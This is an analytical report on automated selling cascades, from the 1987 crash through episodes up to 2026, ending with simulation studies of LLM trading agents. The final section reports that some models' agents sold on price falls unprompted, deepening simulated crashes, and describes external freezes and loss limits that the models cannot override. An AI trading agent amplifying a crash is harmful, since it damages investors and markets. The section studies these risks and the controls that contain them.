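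Critics had suggested that portfolio insurance pushed prices too high in the months before the crash by making funds comfortable with more stock. Miller and colleagues replied that funds might have moved at most $30 billion into stocks for this reason, while American shares had gained about $600 billion since January. But this comparison assumes that each dollar of purchases adds one dollar to the market's value. In the October break, trading in 3 percent of shares accompanied a loss of $1 trillion, so that assumption is unsafe for both rising and falling prices.

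### Whether fast selling explains the rest

Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that part of the missing half came from the speed of the selling. Their formula assumes a normal pace of selling. When someone sells unusually fast, other traders may infer that very bad news is about to come out, and the price drops further than the size of the sale would justify. It recovers when no such news appears.

A smaller event that week fits this idea. On Thursday 22 October, the investor George Soros sold 2,400 S&P 500 futures contracts within minutes of the opening. The price fell 22 percent, compared with a predicted 6.3 percent, and returned to the previous day's close within about two hours. A broker's mistake and a pension fund's orders added to the selling that morning, but including them raises the predicted fall to only 13.9 percent.

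If speed also explains the extra fall on 19 October, that extra fall should have reversed soon after the insurers stopped selling. Some of it did. The Dow had dropped from about 2,500 to 1,700, and by Friday 23 October it had recovered to 1,950, still 22 percent below the starting level. The next Monday it lost 157 points, and the CFTC's survey recorded no index arbitrage that day. The staff treated the lack of a lasting recovery as strong evidence that a change in investors' views, rather than program trading, had caused the crash.

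Prices over a longer period support the cascade explanation slightly more. Haddock (1989), in *An Economic Analysis of the Brady Report*, notes that the Dow stood at 2,011 on 25 August 1988. By then it had regained 39 percent of the drop from 2,500 to 1,700. If sales that carried no news affect prices only temporarily, 39 percent is a crude estimate of the temporary share of the drop, and it lies within the range for κ above. But ten months of other news also affected the 1988 price. And in a market with two resting prices, like the one in Gennotte and Leland's model, prices can stay low long after the selling ends, so the lack of a rebound doesn't rule out a cascade.

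Haddock instead concluded from the same prices that if stocks were due for a large fall anyway, the insurers' early sales only brought it forward. The Dow had dropped 36 percent between the end of 1968 and mid-1970, and 1987 might have been the same kind of decline compressed into a few days. The insurers would then not be responsible for the size of the fall, but they could still be responsible for its speed, which overwhelmed the specialists, the order printers and the payment system.

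### Did the timing fit a cascade?

The Task Force relied on bursts of arbitrage that coincided with sharp price moves as evidence. The SEC's staff made a similar argument about Monday. According to Miller and colleagues, the staff found that portfolio insurance and arbitrage made up no more than 20 percent of the day's trading in S&P 500 stocks, but more than 60 percent in three ten-minute intervals between 1:00 and 2:00.

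Miller and colleagues answered that trades occur one after another, so it is always possible to find an interval short enough that one group made nearly all the trades in it. They asked the exchange's staff to test all the 15-minute intervals on 19 and 20 October instead of selected ones. The staff found no reliable relation between price changes and the trades of pension funds or broker-dealers. The CFTC's staff likewise found that futures hedging on Monday did not peak when futures prices were weakest or slow when they were recovering.

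Testing every interval is the better method, but finding no link between the insurers' sales and price falls does not rule one out. Traders who expected the insurers to sell could lower the price before the insurers' orders arrived, and the insurers sold in response to earlier falls. In either case, the sale and the related fall can occur in different intervals, and a test that looks for both in the same 15 minutes will miss the connection.

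In *The October Crash* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 1988), Santoni looked for delayed effects. He tested the cascade theory against the efficient markets hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all available information. He used minute-by-minute prices of the S&P 500 index and its December futures contract on 16, 19 and 20 October, leaving out the period when futures trading had stopped.

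Santoni reasoned that if falls in futures and stocks cause each other, past changes in each price should help predict the other, and falls in futures should tend to follow earlier falls in futures. In an efficient market, past changes in either price should not help predict changes in futures prices. Stocks may still appear to follow futures, because the index includes old prices and specialists had a duty to smooth price changes.

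| Question | Cascade theory | Efficient markets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do futures changes follow earlier futures changes in the same direction? | Yes | No | No |
| Do past futures changes help predict stock changes? | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Do past stock changes help predict futures changes? | Yes | No | No |
| Are these patterns special to the crash? | Yes | No | No |

On the first question, the only significant correlation came in the first 90 minutes of Monday, and it was negative. A fall in one minute tended to precede a rise in the next, the opposite of a cascade. Changes in the stock index did tend to continue in the same direction, but only for about two minutes on Friday and five on Tuesday. At times during the panic, orders took 10 to 75 minutes to go through, so nobody could have profited from the pattern.

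The test is strong evidence against a loop in which the two markets pushed each other down minute by minute, but it could have missed a slower one. Portfolio insurers ran their models periodically and placed orders in batches, sometimes after a whole weekend, while Santoni looked back no further than 15 minutes. Competition among traders also tends to remove predictable patterns. If traders expect further selling within the hour, they lower the price at once, and the minute-by-minute changes look random even though the expected selling caused the drop. Many stock prices in the index were also out of date, so futures traders could learn little from past changes in the index.

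Santoni raised another objection that the cascade account does not fully resolve. Arbitrage was supposed to carry the selling from the futures market to New York, but it had almost stopped by early afternoon on Monday, and the Dow then lost more than 300 points. The Task Force blamed the halt in arbitrage itself, because very cheap futures frightened off buyers of stock. Portfolio insurers also sold another $660 million of futures in the last hour and a half of futures trading. Each explanation is plausible on its own, but an account in which stocks fall whether arbitrage is working or not is hard to prove wrong.

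### Why markets without program trading fell too

Richard Roll, a finance professor at UCLA, pointed out that stocks also crashed in countries where program trading was rare or absent, and he looked for the cause in new information about the economy. Santoni reports that from 16 to 23 October stocks fell 22 percent in Britain, 12 percent in Germany and Japan, 10 percent in France and 13 percent in the United States. If American portfolio insurers had caused most of the American fall, one would expect it to stand out from the others, but over that week it did not.

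Haddock adds that European markets broke first. He also cites two economists, Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein, as saying that similar breaks occurred abroad without portfolio insurance. Both had worked on the Task Force's staff, so the argument had support beyond the Task Force's opponents.

The order in which markets fell is weaker evidence about the cause of the crash than it seems. London fell before New York opened on Monday, but a hurricane had closed the London market on Friday, so this was British investors' first chance to react to Friday's 4.6 percent fall in the Dow. Some American funds also sold in London to get ahead of the selling they expected in New York, including one group that sold nearly $90 million of American stocks. Tokyo's large fall came only after New York's Monday session.

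Foreign investors may also have treated the fall in American prices as news. An investor in Frankfurt who saw the Dow drop 508 points could reasonably suspect that the sellers in New York knew something, even if they were only following a formula. The foreign crashes would then be partly an effect of the American one. Comparing the size of the falls can't distinguish this effect from shared bad news, because markets would fall together in either case.

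News can cause a large fall in stock prices without a dramatic announcement. In a standard formula, a stock's price is next year's dividend divided by the difference between the return investors require and the dividend growth they expect. With a dividend of $4, a required return of 10 percent and expected growth of 6 percent, the price is $4 ÷ 0.04, or $100. If investors lower their growth forecast to 5 percent, the price falls to $80. Before the crash, many investors already considered stocks too expensive, and rising interest rates had increased the return they required. But this account doesn't explain why so many of them changed their minds on the same Monday. Nicholas Katzenbach, who led an inquiry for the New York Stock Exchange, found no major or unexpected crisis on that day or just before it.

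The foreign evidence shows that a market can crash without automated selling of its own, but it cannot show how much such selling added to the crash in the United States, the one market that had a great deal of it.

### People who sold like programs

Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, offered an explanation that needs neither big news nor computers. He surveyed investors right after the crash, and 605 individuals and 284 institutions replied. About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions said they had been thinking or talking about 1929 in the few days before the crash. In his account, when prices dropped sharply in the week of 14 October, many investors wondered whether this was the crash they had been half expecting, and on Monday they acted as if it were.

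Shiller also asked respondents how important various news stories had been to them on 19 October, and left space for them to add others. The most common addition was a worry about too much debt. Only three institutions and no individuals mentioned the takeover bill, one of the two events that the Task Force said had started the decline.

That last result is weaker than it sounds. Respondents had to write in the bill unprompted, and the question was about Monday, five days after the bill had its effect. The bill mattered most to the specialized traders who held shares in takeover targets, and a broad survey would include few of them. Answers given after a crash may also reflect what people had since read about it. Shiller himself said that researchers had not measured such psychological factors well enough to establish their importance.

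His evidence fits a feedback loop well, but one that ran partly through people. If he was right that many insured funds would have sold even without a formula, the insurers' total sales overstate how much selling the programs added. A fair estimate would subtract what those funds would have sold anyway, but no survey collected that information from them.

### Which claims survive

Portfolio insurers were by far the largest net sellers among institutions on 19 October, and neither the Chicago committee nor the CFTC's staff gave figures that contradict this. Their sales very probably deepened and accelerated the fall. The claim that they caused most of it has much less support, because even the highest estimates of price impact leave about half the fall unexplained. The opposite claim, that sales of this size could hardly matter, relies on estimates for calm markets with well-informed buyers.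 A κ between about 0.1 and 0.5 seems most reasonable for the whole episode, though it may have been higher for short periods.

Index arbitrage deserves less blame for the 1987 crash than its reputation suggests. It carried selling from one market to the other but created little selling of its own, and Miller and colleagues observe that trading was most chaotic when arbitrage had stopped. The evidence most clearly contradicts the version of the cascade in which selling spiralled minute by minute between Chicago and New York.

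Better records could have narrowed the range. The Task Force knew who had sold, but not which sales a formula had required, which sales a manager had chosen to make, or which orders a firm had held back. With that information, an analyst could have measured how strongly portfolio insurers responded to each price fall instead of inferring it. The CFTC's staff also had trouble getting records of the stock side of arbitrage trades and asked for better data collection.

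Price impact was the largest uncertainty. One institution sold 13 batches of stock on Monday, each worth just under $100 million, and these sales offered a chance to measure it. An analyst who knew the exact times could compare prices just before and after each batch, and see how much of each drop reversed before the next batch. Batches sent on a fixed schedule would be the most useful, because falling prices could not have affected their timing.

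How much damage automated selling did also depends on why many institutions with cash stayed out of the market on 19 October. If they thought companies were worth less, the fall was mainly a response to news. But if they were waiting for the portfolio insurers to finish selling, or had mistaken the insurers' sales for a sign of bad news, automated selling did more damage than its volume suggests. Shiller sent out his questionnaire within days of the crash, when investors could still remember their reasons. One more question, asking these institutions why they stayed out, would have been more useful than most of the later calculations.

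## Comparing 1987 with later automated sell-offs

Automated or rule-bound selling has contributed to at least six sharp market falls since 1987. One reversed within minutes, while another ended only after a central bank bought government bonds. Comparing these falls with the October 1987 crash helps to separate what was peculiar to that crash from what tends to happen whenever many investors have to sell by rule.

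### A fall that reversed within minutes

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indexes were already down more than 4 percent when they dropped another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. These figures come from a joint report by CFTC and SEC staff. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's summary.

The staffs traced the fall to an investor who sold 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge a stock portfolio. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor's program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Unlike portfolio insurance, it responded only to volume.

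Many of the program's first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within seconds. They were soon reselling to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Each resale raised trading volume, which made the program sell more contracts in the next minute. This loop was probably too weak to run away, because the program's own orders could keep growing this way only if each contract changed hands more than 11 times within a minute (1 ÷ 0.09). The worse flaw was the assumption that high volume meant good liquidity, since volume was very high in those 14 seconds even though hardly anyone wanted to keep what they bought.

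At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the program had not finished. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that one firm executed only sell orders from 2:32 to 2:51. The firm therefore sold during both the fall and the first minutes of the recovery, which suggests that the fall depended on a brief shortage of buyers as well as the size of the sale. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, which accounts for about half of the 1987 fall, predicts a fall of less than 1 percent in this case.

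The Chicago Mercantile Exchange rejected the diagnosis, calling the orders legitimate hedging in a market that was already deteriorating. It noted that they made up 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program ran. The 9 percent figure is weak evidence, because the program's rule kept its share near that level regardless of how much harm the program did.

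Others blamed the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and co-authors, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), used records of every E-mini trade and found that the most active of these firms did not change how they traded as prices fell. They kept their holdings small, as usual, so they could not absorb a large sale. In 2015 American prosecutors also blamed the London trader Navinder Sarao, who later pleaded guilty to placing orders that he meant to cancel. Such orders can make selling pressure look heavier than it is, but nobody has shown that his would have caused the crash without the large sale.

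### Cascades that used up their own fuel

On 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell 4 percent. The VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the next month, jumped 20 points. *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (Bank for International Settlements, 2018) notes that this was the VIX's largest daily rise since the 1987 crash and far more than a 4 percent fall in stocks would normally bring.

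During the calm before it, as the IMF's *Volatility Strikes Back* (2018) describes, products that profited from low volatility had become popular. Many of them promised investors the daily return on VIX futures multiplied by a fixed number L. Such a product has to adjust its position near the end of each day:

required trade = assets × (L² − L) × the day's return

L is 2 for a fund that doubles the daily return, and −1 for an inverse fund, which gains when the futures fall. Both values make L² − L equal to 2, so both funds must buy after a rise and sell after a fall. Suppose an inverse fund starts the day with $1 billion of assets and a $1 billion bet against VIX futures. If the futures rise 30 percent, the fund loses $300 million and the bet grows to $1.3 billion. To bring the bet back in line with its remaining $700 million of assets, the fund must buy $600 million of futures, which pushes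 their price up further.

Strong wage figures on the previous Friday had started the rise in volatility. On Monday afternoon, other traders could estimate how much these products would have to buy, and the BIS found signs that some bid up the futures before the products' orders arrived.

The buying stopped once the products had covered their positions. Credit Suisse closed one of the largest inverse products, which had lost more than 90 percent of its value in a day. There is dispute over how much of the jump in the VIX came from this rebalancing. Maizels (2018), in *Is the tail wagging the dog?*, attributes some of it to rebalancing and notes that interest rate and currency volatility measures moved much less. That difference is evidence against a general change in how investors viewed risk. According to Central Bank News (2018), Claudio Borio of the BIS said the day was reminiscent of program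 trading and portfolio insurance in 1987. The feedback was similar, but it ran mainly through the small market for VIX futures, and stocks fell less than a fifth as much as in 1987.

Crypto exchanges closed positions even more abruptly on 10 October 2025. A trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 bet on rising prices in perpetual futures loses the whole deposit if the price falls 10 percent, so the exchange closes the position by selling before that point. If these sales don't cover the losses, the exchange may turn to a last resort called autodeleveraging. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that the exchange then closes profitable positions by a published rule, so traders who bet correctly bear part of the loss.

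President Trump had announced new tariffs on Chinese goods that afternoon, and crypto prices were already falling. Exchanges closed roughly $19 billion of positions within a day. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) records automatic closures of winning positions on several major exchanges, including Binance and Hyperliquid. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports about $2.05 billion of these closures on Hyperliquid, most of them in the five minutes from 21:16 UTC.

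Closing a winning trader's position against a losing trader's weakens the loop because no sell order reaches the market. But it can also create a new seller. A trader who owned coins and had bet against them in futures was protected from falling prices until the exchange closed the bet, and then had a reason to sell the coins. Prices recovered part of their loss within the hour, once most of the forced orders had gone through.

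The tariff news made prices fall, but some fell much further on one exchange than on another. Critics blamed Binance, which used its own exchange's prices to value certain coins that customers had pledged as collateral. Those prices dropped far below prices elsewhere, so Binance could close positions that another exchange would have left open. Binance later compensated some affected customers.

### Falls that took days to turn

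A cascade among quantitative hedge funds in August 2007 hardly showed in the main share indexes. These funds buy stocks their models rate as cheap and bet against stocks they rate as expensive, mostly with borrowed money. When a fund has to reduce its positions, it sells the first group and buys back the second, so the average share price may not move. The S&P 500 rose on each of the first three days of the week of the cascade.

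One fund's trades can cause severe losses at funds with similar positions. For example, a fund might have $10 million of capital, own $40 million of stocks and have sold short $40 million of others. If another fund's trades lower the prices of the stocks it owns by 1 percent and raise the prices of those it has shorted by 1 percent, it loses $0.8 million, or 8 percent of its capital. To bring each side back to four times its capital, it must sell 7 percent of the stocks it owns and buy back 9 percent of those it shorted. Those trades then move prices against the next fund with similar positions.

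Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggest that the first seller was a large fund or trading desk facing a margin call. They place the main sale between the opening and 1:00 p.m. on Monday 6 August, after a smaller 45-minute sale on 1 August. In their account, market makers also began to withdraw on 8 August. Prices reversed on Friday 10 August, when a simulated strategy regained almost 6 percent after losing nearly 7 percent in three days. Goldman Sachs did not announce $3 billion of new money for one of its funds until the following Monday.

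Khandani and Lo inferred all this from share prices and simulated portfolios, without seeing the funds' orders. Their evidence for a shortage of market makers is fairly good, because a simulated market-making strategy lost money that week but was profitable before and after. Their evidence for a single forced seller is weaker.

South Korea had a longer and much more public episode in 2026. On 27 May the Korea Exchange listed 16 funds that offered twice the daily return, or twice its opposite, on shares of Samsung Electronics or SK Hynix. The two chipmakers make up about half of the Kospi, the main share index. *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the exchange halted the whole market seven times over the next three months, more often than in the previous 26 years.

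Leveraged funds follow the same formula as the volatility products of 2018. L² − L is 2 for a fund that returns twice the daily return, and 6 for one that returns twice the opposite of the daily return. On 5 June, SK Hynix fell 9.9 percent while leveraged funds around the world that tracked it held 21.5 trillion won. Under the formula, they had to sell about 4.3 trillion won of the stock, or 36 percent of an average day's trading. Most of this selling had to happen near the close, in a short period that normally accounts for a tenth of the day's trading.

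Anyone could calculate the funds' sell order from published figures. That should have reassured buyers, but it also let other traders sell earlier in the day and buy back from the funds at the close. Their sales pushed the price down, and the lower price made the funds' order bigger. Zhao tested for this using American news that came out before the Korean market opened. A price change that reflects lasting news should last, but on average 75 percent of the two stocks' first-day response had disappeared by the next close. Zhao found no such reversal in other Korean stocks, or in these two before the funds existed.

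Zhao estimates that without the feedback, SK Hynix's annualized volatility over nine weeks would have been 100 percent instead of 136.7 percent. If the funds multiplied every price move by 1 ÷ (1 − κ), where κ is the loop gain, κ would be about 0.27. This value is rough because the reversals also add to volatility.

The effect also spread from one company to the other. Woo (2026), in *The Loop-Gain Matrix*, found that after the launch Samsung's closing price began to overreact to SK Hynix's move that day and then partly reverse overnight. In 182 pairs of other large Korean companies, very few showed a link that strong. For a one-way link, Woo's formula is

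extra move in Samsung per 1% move in SK Hynix = c ÷ ((1 − κ for SK Hynix) × (1 − κ for Samsung))

Here c is the direct effect of the SK Hynix funds' trades on Samsung. With an assumed c of 0.1, a κ of 0.5 for SK Hynix and Woo's estimate of 0.24 for Samsung, a 10 percent fall in SK Hynix's share price lowers Samsung's by another 2.6 percent. A regulator who looked only at Samsung's own funds would miss the effect of the SK Hynix funds.

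By 29 July the Kospi had fallen about 40 percent from its June peak. On 31 July it rose 17.9 percent, the largest daily gain in its history. *KOSPI rockets 18% in record-breaking rally* (Lee, 2026) reports that foreign investors bought a net 7.2 trillion won of shares that day, while *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee* (Lee and Cha, 2026) reports record sales by individuals. The funds' rule now required them to buy instead of sell. Technology stocks were also rallying, so the rule was not the only reason for the rebound.

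Korean officials accepted part of the blame. The finance ministry said trading in these products had "contributed to heightened market volatility" (The Straits Times, *South Korea steps up leverage ETF curbs after market rout*, 2026). But the Kospi had fallen more than 12 percent in a day in March, before the 16 funds existed. *Leveraged ETFs may have fuelled Kospi plunge* attributes much of that fall to Korea's dependence on Middle Eastern oil, though older leveraged funds may have added to it. SK Hynix also reported disappointing earnings on 29 July. Zhao's simulation suggests that the feedback made the July decline more volatile but changed its size only modestly. The evidence is therefore much stronger that the funds added volatility than that they caused the slump.

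### Pension funds that could not raise cash in time

Many British pension schemes had invested through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds to match the pensions they have to pay decades into the future. These funds bought long-term British government bonds (gilts), partly with borrowed money. When interest rates rise, gilt prices fall, and lenders ask the funds for more collateral.

Suppose an LDI fund has £30 million of its own capital and £60 million of loans, and holds £90 million of gilts. If gilt prices fall 10 percent, the gilts are worth £81 million and the capital drops to £21 million. To bring its holdings back to three times its capital, the fund must sell £18 million of gilts. This is the portfolio insurer's formula with a multiplier of 3. However, the fund can avoid selling if the pension schemes that own it put in £6 million of cash, which raises its capital to £27 million.

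On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Yields on 30-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point in four days. The LDI sector sold £36 billion of gilts in three weeks, and three firms made 70 percent of the sector's sales during the most intense stress, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper explores ‘anatomy’ of gilts crisis*. Selling by portfolio insurers in 1987 was similarly concentrated.

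Many pension schemes had enough money to prevent these sales. Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024) found in *Fire sales of safe assets* that the money reached the schemes' LDI funds too slowly, because of operational problems and because the schemes held it separately from the funds. The delay was worst for pooled funds, which invest for several schemes at once. Higher interest rates also reduced the present value of the pensions the schemes owed, so a scheme could become better funded while its LDI fund was running out of cash.

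The Bank of England announced on 28 September that it would buy long-term gilts, and it had bought £19.3 billion by the time it stopped on 14 October. The Bank's *Financial stability buy/sell tools* credits the purchases with breaking the feedback loop and giving the funds time. Yields dropped sharply on the day of the announcement, before the Bank had bought much, so the promise to buy probably helped break the loop.

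Pinter and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in gilt prices to the forced sales and suggest that fiscal policy accounted for the rest. That implies an average κ of about 0.5, at the top of the range that seems reasonable for 1987. They had records of individual trades, so their estimate is better supported than any for 1987. It still depends on what gilts would have been worth without the forced sales, which nobody could observe.

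A pause of a few seconds was enough in 2010 but would not have been in 2022, because the sellers were in different positions. The investor in 2010 wanted to sell a fixed number of contracts and could have waited. An LDI fund in 2022 owed collateral the same day, and each fall in gilt prices increased the amount. Closing the gilt market for an hour would have left that debt in place, and the pension schemes needed days to send the money.

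### Heavy automated selling without a cascade

American leveraged funds follow the same rule as the Korean ones and trade far more money. AMRO, an official body that monitors East Asian economies, estimates that they rebalanced about $50 billion a day in 2026, roughly four times the level at the start of the year. Yet Zhao found none of the reversals seen in Korea, either in American indexes or in individual American stocks tracked by leveraged funds.

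The main difference is the size of the order relative to the market. Rebalancing in SK Hynix averaged 22.4 percent of the stock's daily trading and reached 50.4 percent on the worst day. For the largest American index funds, the share is between a tenth and a hundredth of the Korean average. A trader who anticipates a small order can profit by taking the other side at the close, which steadies the price, but if the order is large enough, trading ahead of it may be more profitable.

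New money from investors can also offset the rebalancing. AMRO notes that people who buy leveraged funds often put in more money after a fall. If a fund has $100 of assets and $200 of exposure, a 1 percent fall leaves it with $98 of assets and $198 of exposure. Those assets support only $196 of exposure, so the fund has to sell $2. One dollar of new money raises its assets to $99, which support $198 of exposure, so it no longer has to sell. This protection may fail in a large fall, since investors who have lost a lot may stop buying.

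Individual companies make a closer comparison. Zhao estimates that MicroStrategy, an American firm with large Bitcoin holdings, had about the same loop gain as Samsung. Woo looked for links between MicroStrategy, Bitcoin and the crypto exchange Coinbase like the one between SK Hynix and Samsung, and found none. Woo attributes this to the much deeper American closing market, where trades in one company hardly move another. If that is right, Samsung's trouble came partly from the funds that tracked SK Hynix.

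According to the joint report, the investor behind the 2010 sale had sold 75,000 E-mini contracts in one day some months earlier, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. That sale took more than five hours and caused no crash. The market was also calmer that day, so the slower method doesn't fully explain the different outcome.

### Which features of 1987 recur

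Forced sales that grew with the seller's losses appeared in every later case except 2010. Traders acting ahead of a predictable order were important in 2018 and 2026, as they had been on the Friday before the 1987 crash. Hidden selling was less common, though it fits 2007 and perhaps 2010. In Korea, the public knew the rule and could calculate the order, but the feedback was still strong. Disclosure therefore does not necessarily make a large selling rule safe.

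How a cascade ends depends both on whether the sellers can stop and on whether someone with cash can reach them in time. Private buyers were enough in 2007, 2010 and 2026. In 2018 and 2025 the forced orders ended mainly because the positions were gone. Only the gilt crisis required a central bank to buy bonds directly. October 1987 was an intermediate case because the Federal Reserve promised to support the financial system, but companies and investors bought the shares.

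| Episode | Selling rule | What linked the sellers | Trigger | Size and speed | What stopped it | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | Portfolio insurance | Same kind of formula, futures and stocks | Trade deficit, interest rates, takeover bill | Dow down 22.6% in a day | Federal Reserve support, share buybacks | Insurers' sales or a new view of share values |
| August 2007 | Cutting positions after losses | Similar stock portfolios | Probably one fund's forced sale | Simulated loss of nearly 7% in three days | Prices turned within the week | Who sold first, and how much market makers' withdrawal mattered |
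| May 2010 | 9% of the previous minute's volume | Fast traders reselling to one another | A large hedge in a falling market | Further 5–6% fall in minutes | Five-second pause, then buyers | One large sale, other traders or general fear |
| February 2018 | Daily rebalancing of volatility products | Same VIX futures, same time of day | Rising volatility after wage figures | VIX up 20 points in a day | Products had covered their positions | How much of the jump was rebalancing |
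| September 2022 | Selling gilts to limit borrowing and meet collateral calls | Same long-term gilts | Government tax cuts | Yields up over 1 point in four days | £19.3 billion of central bank purchases | Forced sales or fiscal policy |
| October 2025 | Automatic closure of positions short of margin | Shared collateral and exchanges | Tariff news | About $19 billion closed within a day | Positions gone, buyers returned | News or the exchanges' own rules |
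| June–July 2026, South Korea | Daily rebalancing of leveraged funds | Two chipmakers, same closing period | Swings in chip stocks | Kospi down about 40% from its peak in five weeks | Foreign and institutional buyers | Funds or falling hopes for chipmakers |
| American leveraged funds, 2026 (no cascade) | Same as in South Korea | Same closing period, but deeper markets | Daily price changes | About $50 billion a day | Nothing to stop | Whether new money and early traders would still help in a severe fall |

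## Testing how AI trading agents behave together

People wrote the selling rules behind most of these episodes, so an analyst could in principle read a rule and calculate the sales it required. That may be impossible with an AI agent, a system that uses an AI model to take a series of actions, such as placing trades, with little or no human approval of each one. Many agents use a large language model (LLM), which produces text in response to written requests. An LLM agent may sell when prices fall even though nobody told it to, so the analyst has to test it with falling prices and record its orders.

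Testing one agent is not enough, because one agent selling a few hundred shares barely moves the price. To test a population, the analyst first measures how a single agent responds to many market conditions. The analyst then puts many agents with those responses into a simulated market and raises their number until the outcome changes. Finally, the analyst repeats the same runs with one control switched on. Each repeated run generates its random numbers from the same starting number, called a seed, as the original, so both face identical shocks and any difference comes from the control. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) varied models and instructions in much the same way, in a market where agents exchanged books.

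### From one model's answers to a crash

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, followed all of these steps with three models: OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash. They gave each model 108 market descriptions, three times each, and asked each time for one order to buy, sell or hold. The descriptions combined nine price changes over the previous five minutes, from −6 to +6 percent, with three stocks, two positions (300 shares, either just bought or already at a 3 percent loss) and either no news or a negative report.

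Without news, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 percent of cases when the price had dropped 6 percent and the position was already at a loss. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sold in up to a third of cases if it was losing money.

In the simulated market, traders buy and sell one asset, worth $100, for an hour. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price falls below $100. If someone sells 200 shares a second, the price should settle near $97.50, where value traders buy at the same rate. A program that sold at that rate for ten minutes, 120,000 shares in total, lowered the price by 2.6 percent on its own. A larger program, which sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, lowered it by 9.2 percent, about the size of the 2010 crash. The price impact of an order rises up to fivefold as volatility increases.

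Each agent manages 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, about as long as one widely used academic trading agent took to decide. The agents start at different points in that cycle. At each decision, an agent buys or sells with the probability that Wang and Saxena had measured for its model. An agent that sells will sell all its shares in one order. They ran each setting 50 times, with up to 800 agents, and counted a run as a crash if the price fell at least 5 percent below $100.

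Without agents, the smaller program never came close to causing a crash. With 200 DeepSeek agents, 32 percent of runs crashed, and with 300, 94 percent did. The extra 100 agents owned only a quarter as many shares as the program was selling. Gemini agents were less dangerous, but the market still crashed in 58 percent of runs with 600 of them and 92 percent with 800. Luna agents did not add to the fall because they did not react to price changes.

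DeepSeek agents also deepened the larger fall, from 9.2 percent to 13.8 percent with 200 agents, 17.3 percent with 400 and 23.7 percent with 800. If feedback accounts for the whole difference, the average loop gain with 400 agents was about 1 − 9.2 ÷ 17.3, or 0.47. Having 400 agents decide every 60 seconds instead of every 240 deepened the fall to 35.9 percent, because they sold again before the value traders had absorbed the earlier sales.

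The probabilities behind these results come from only nine answers per market condition. When Wang and Saxena redrew those answers at random, 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the larger fall to between 15.8 and 18.1 percent. But with 300 agents, the share of runs with the smaller program that crashed ranged from 40 to 100 percent. The finding that agents deepen a fall is therefore fairly firm within this market, but the number of agents at the tipping point is uncertain.

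Wang and Saxena also tested false negative news, with no other shock. All three models usually sold, and once there were 300 agents, every run crashed. In a smaller test, Luna chose each agent's orders live, based on prices that the other agents had already moved. The market crashed about as often as it had with the measured probabilities, which supports using a table of recorded answers in place of thousands of live decisions.

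### Changing one control at a time

Wang and Saxena chose their controls after reviewing 15 published designs for trading agents. None of the designs described a way to halt trading without waiting for the LLM, and none of the seven with public code enforced a loss or position limit outside the LLM.

One control freezes new orders for ten minutes if the price falls by more than three times its normal variation within a minute. Another limits each agent to 300 shares and halts it once it has lost 3 percent of the value of a full position. Both rely on prices and positions that the broker can see, so nothing the LLM reads or writes can override them. The table shows the average deepest fall, in percent, with 400 agents.

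| | Smaller program, DeepSeek | Smaller program, Gemini | Larger program, DeepSeek | Larger program, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 6.7 | 4.6 | 17.3 | 10.8 |
| Order freeze | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Loss and position limits | 3.3 | 3.3 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Freeze and limits | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The freeze removed the agents' effect entirely, and the limits removed most or all of it. Wang and Saxena then varied the market's depth, the agents' timing, the mix of models and other assumptions. In all 15 settings, the two controls together kept the price within 1.1 percentage points of its level without agents. They also modeled the pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks. The pause started twice in a typical run of the larger program, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall to 12.9 percent.

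An agent's response to reaching its limit matters as much as the limit itself. When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss order at the same 3 percent loss, 400 of 450 runs ended with the price down by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents to their limits, and those agents sold too. The freeze could not prevent the collapse because stop-loss orders bypass it in this design.

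One drawback of halting is that the agents' own trades can set off the freeze without any shock. This happened an average of 0.6 times in an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. Halting could also trap an owner in a stock whose true value has fallen. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the asset's true value by 8 percent. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about another 10 percent below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held the shares. With controls, the price settled close to the new value. This comparison favors halting because the simulated price always returns to a known value. If a real stock kept falling for days, an owner whose agent could not sell might lose much more.

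### More agents, fewer providers and the same risk rules

Kohli studied selling over days instead of minutes by agents that manage people's savings. The model contains 20 large American stocks, with price changes drawn from real data for 1990 to 2022. Each client's agent predicts which stocks will do well, chooses target holdings, checks the risk and trades. The agents follow programmed rules and are not LLMs. The company that supplies a client's AI model affects the agent's predictions but not its risk rules. Half of the agents cut their holdings when volatility exceeds a target, and 30 percent halve their holdings after a large loss.

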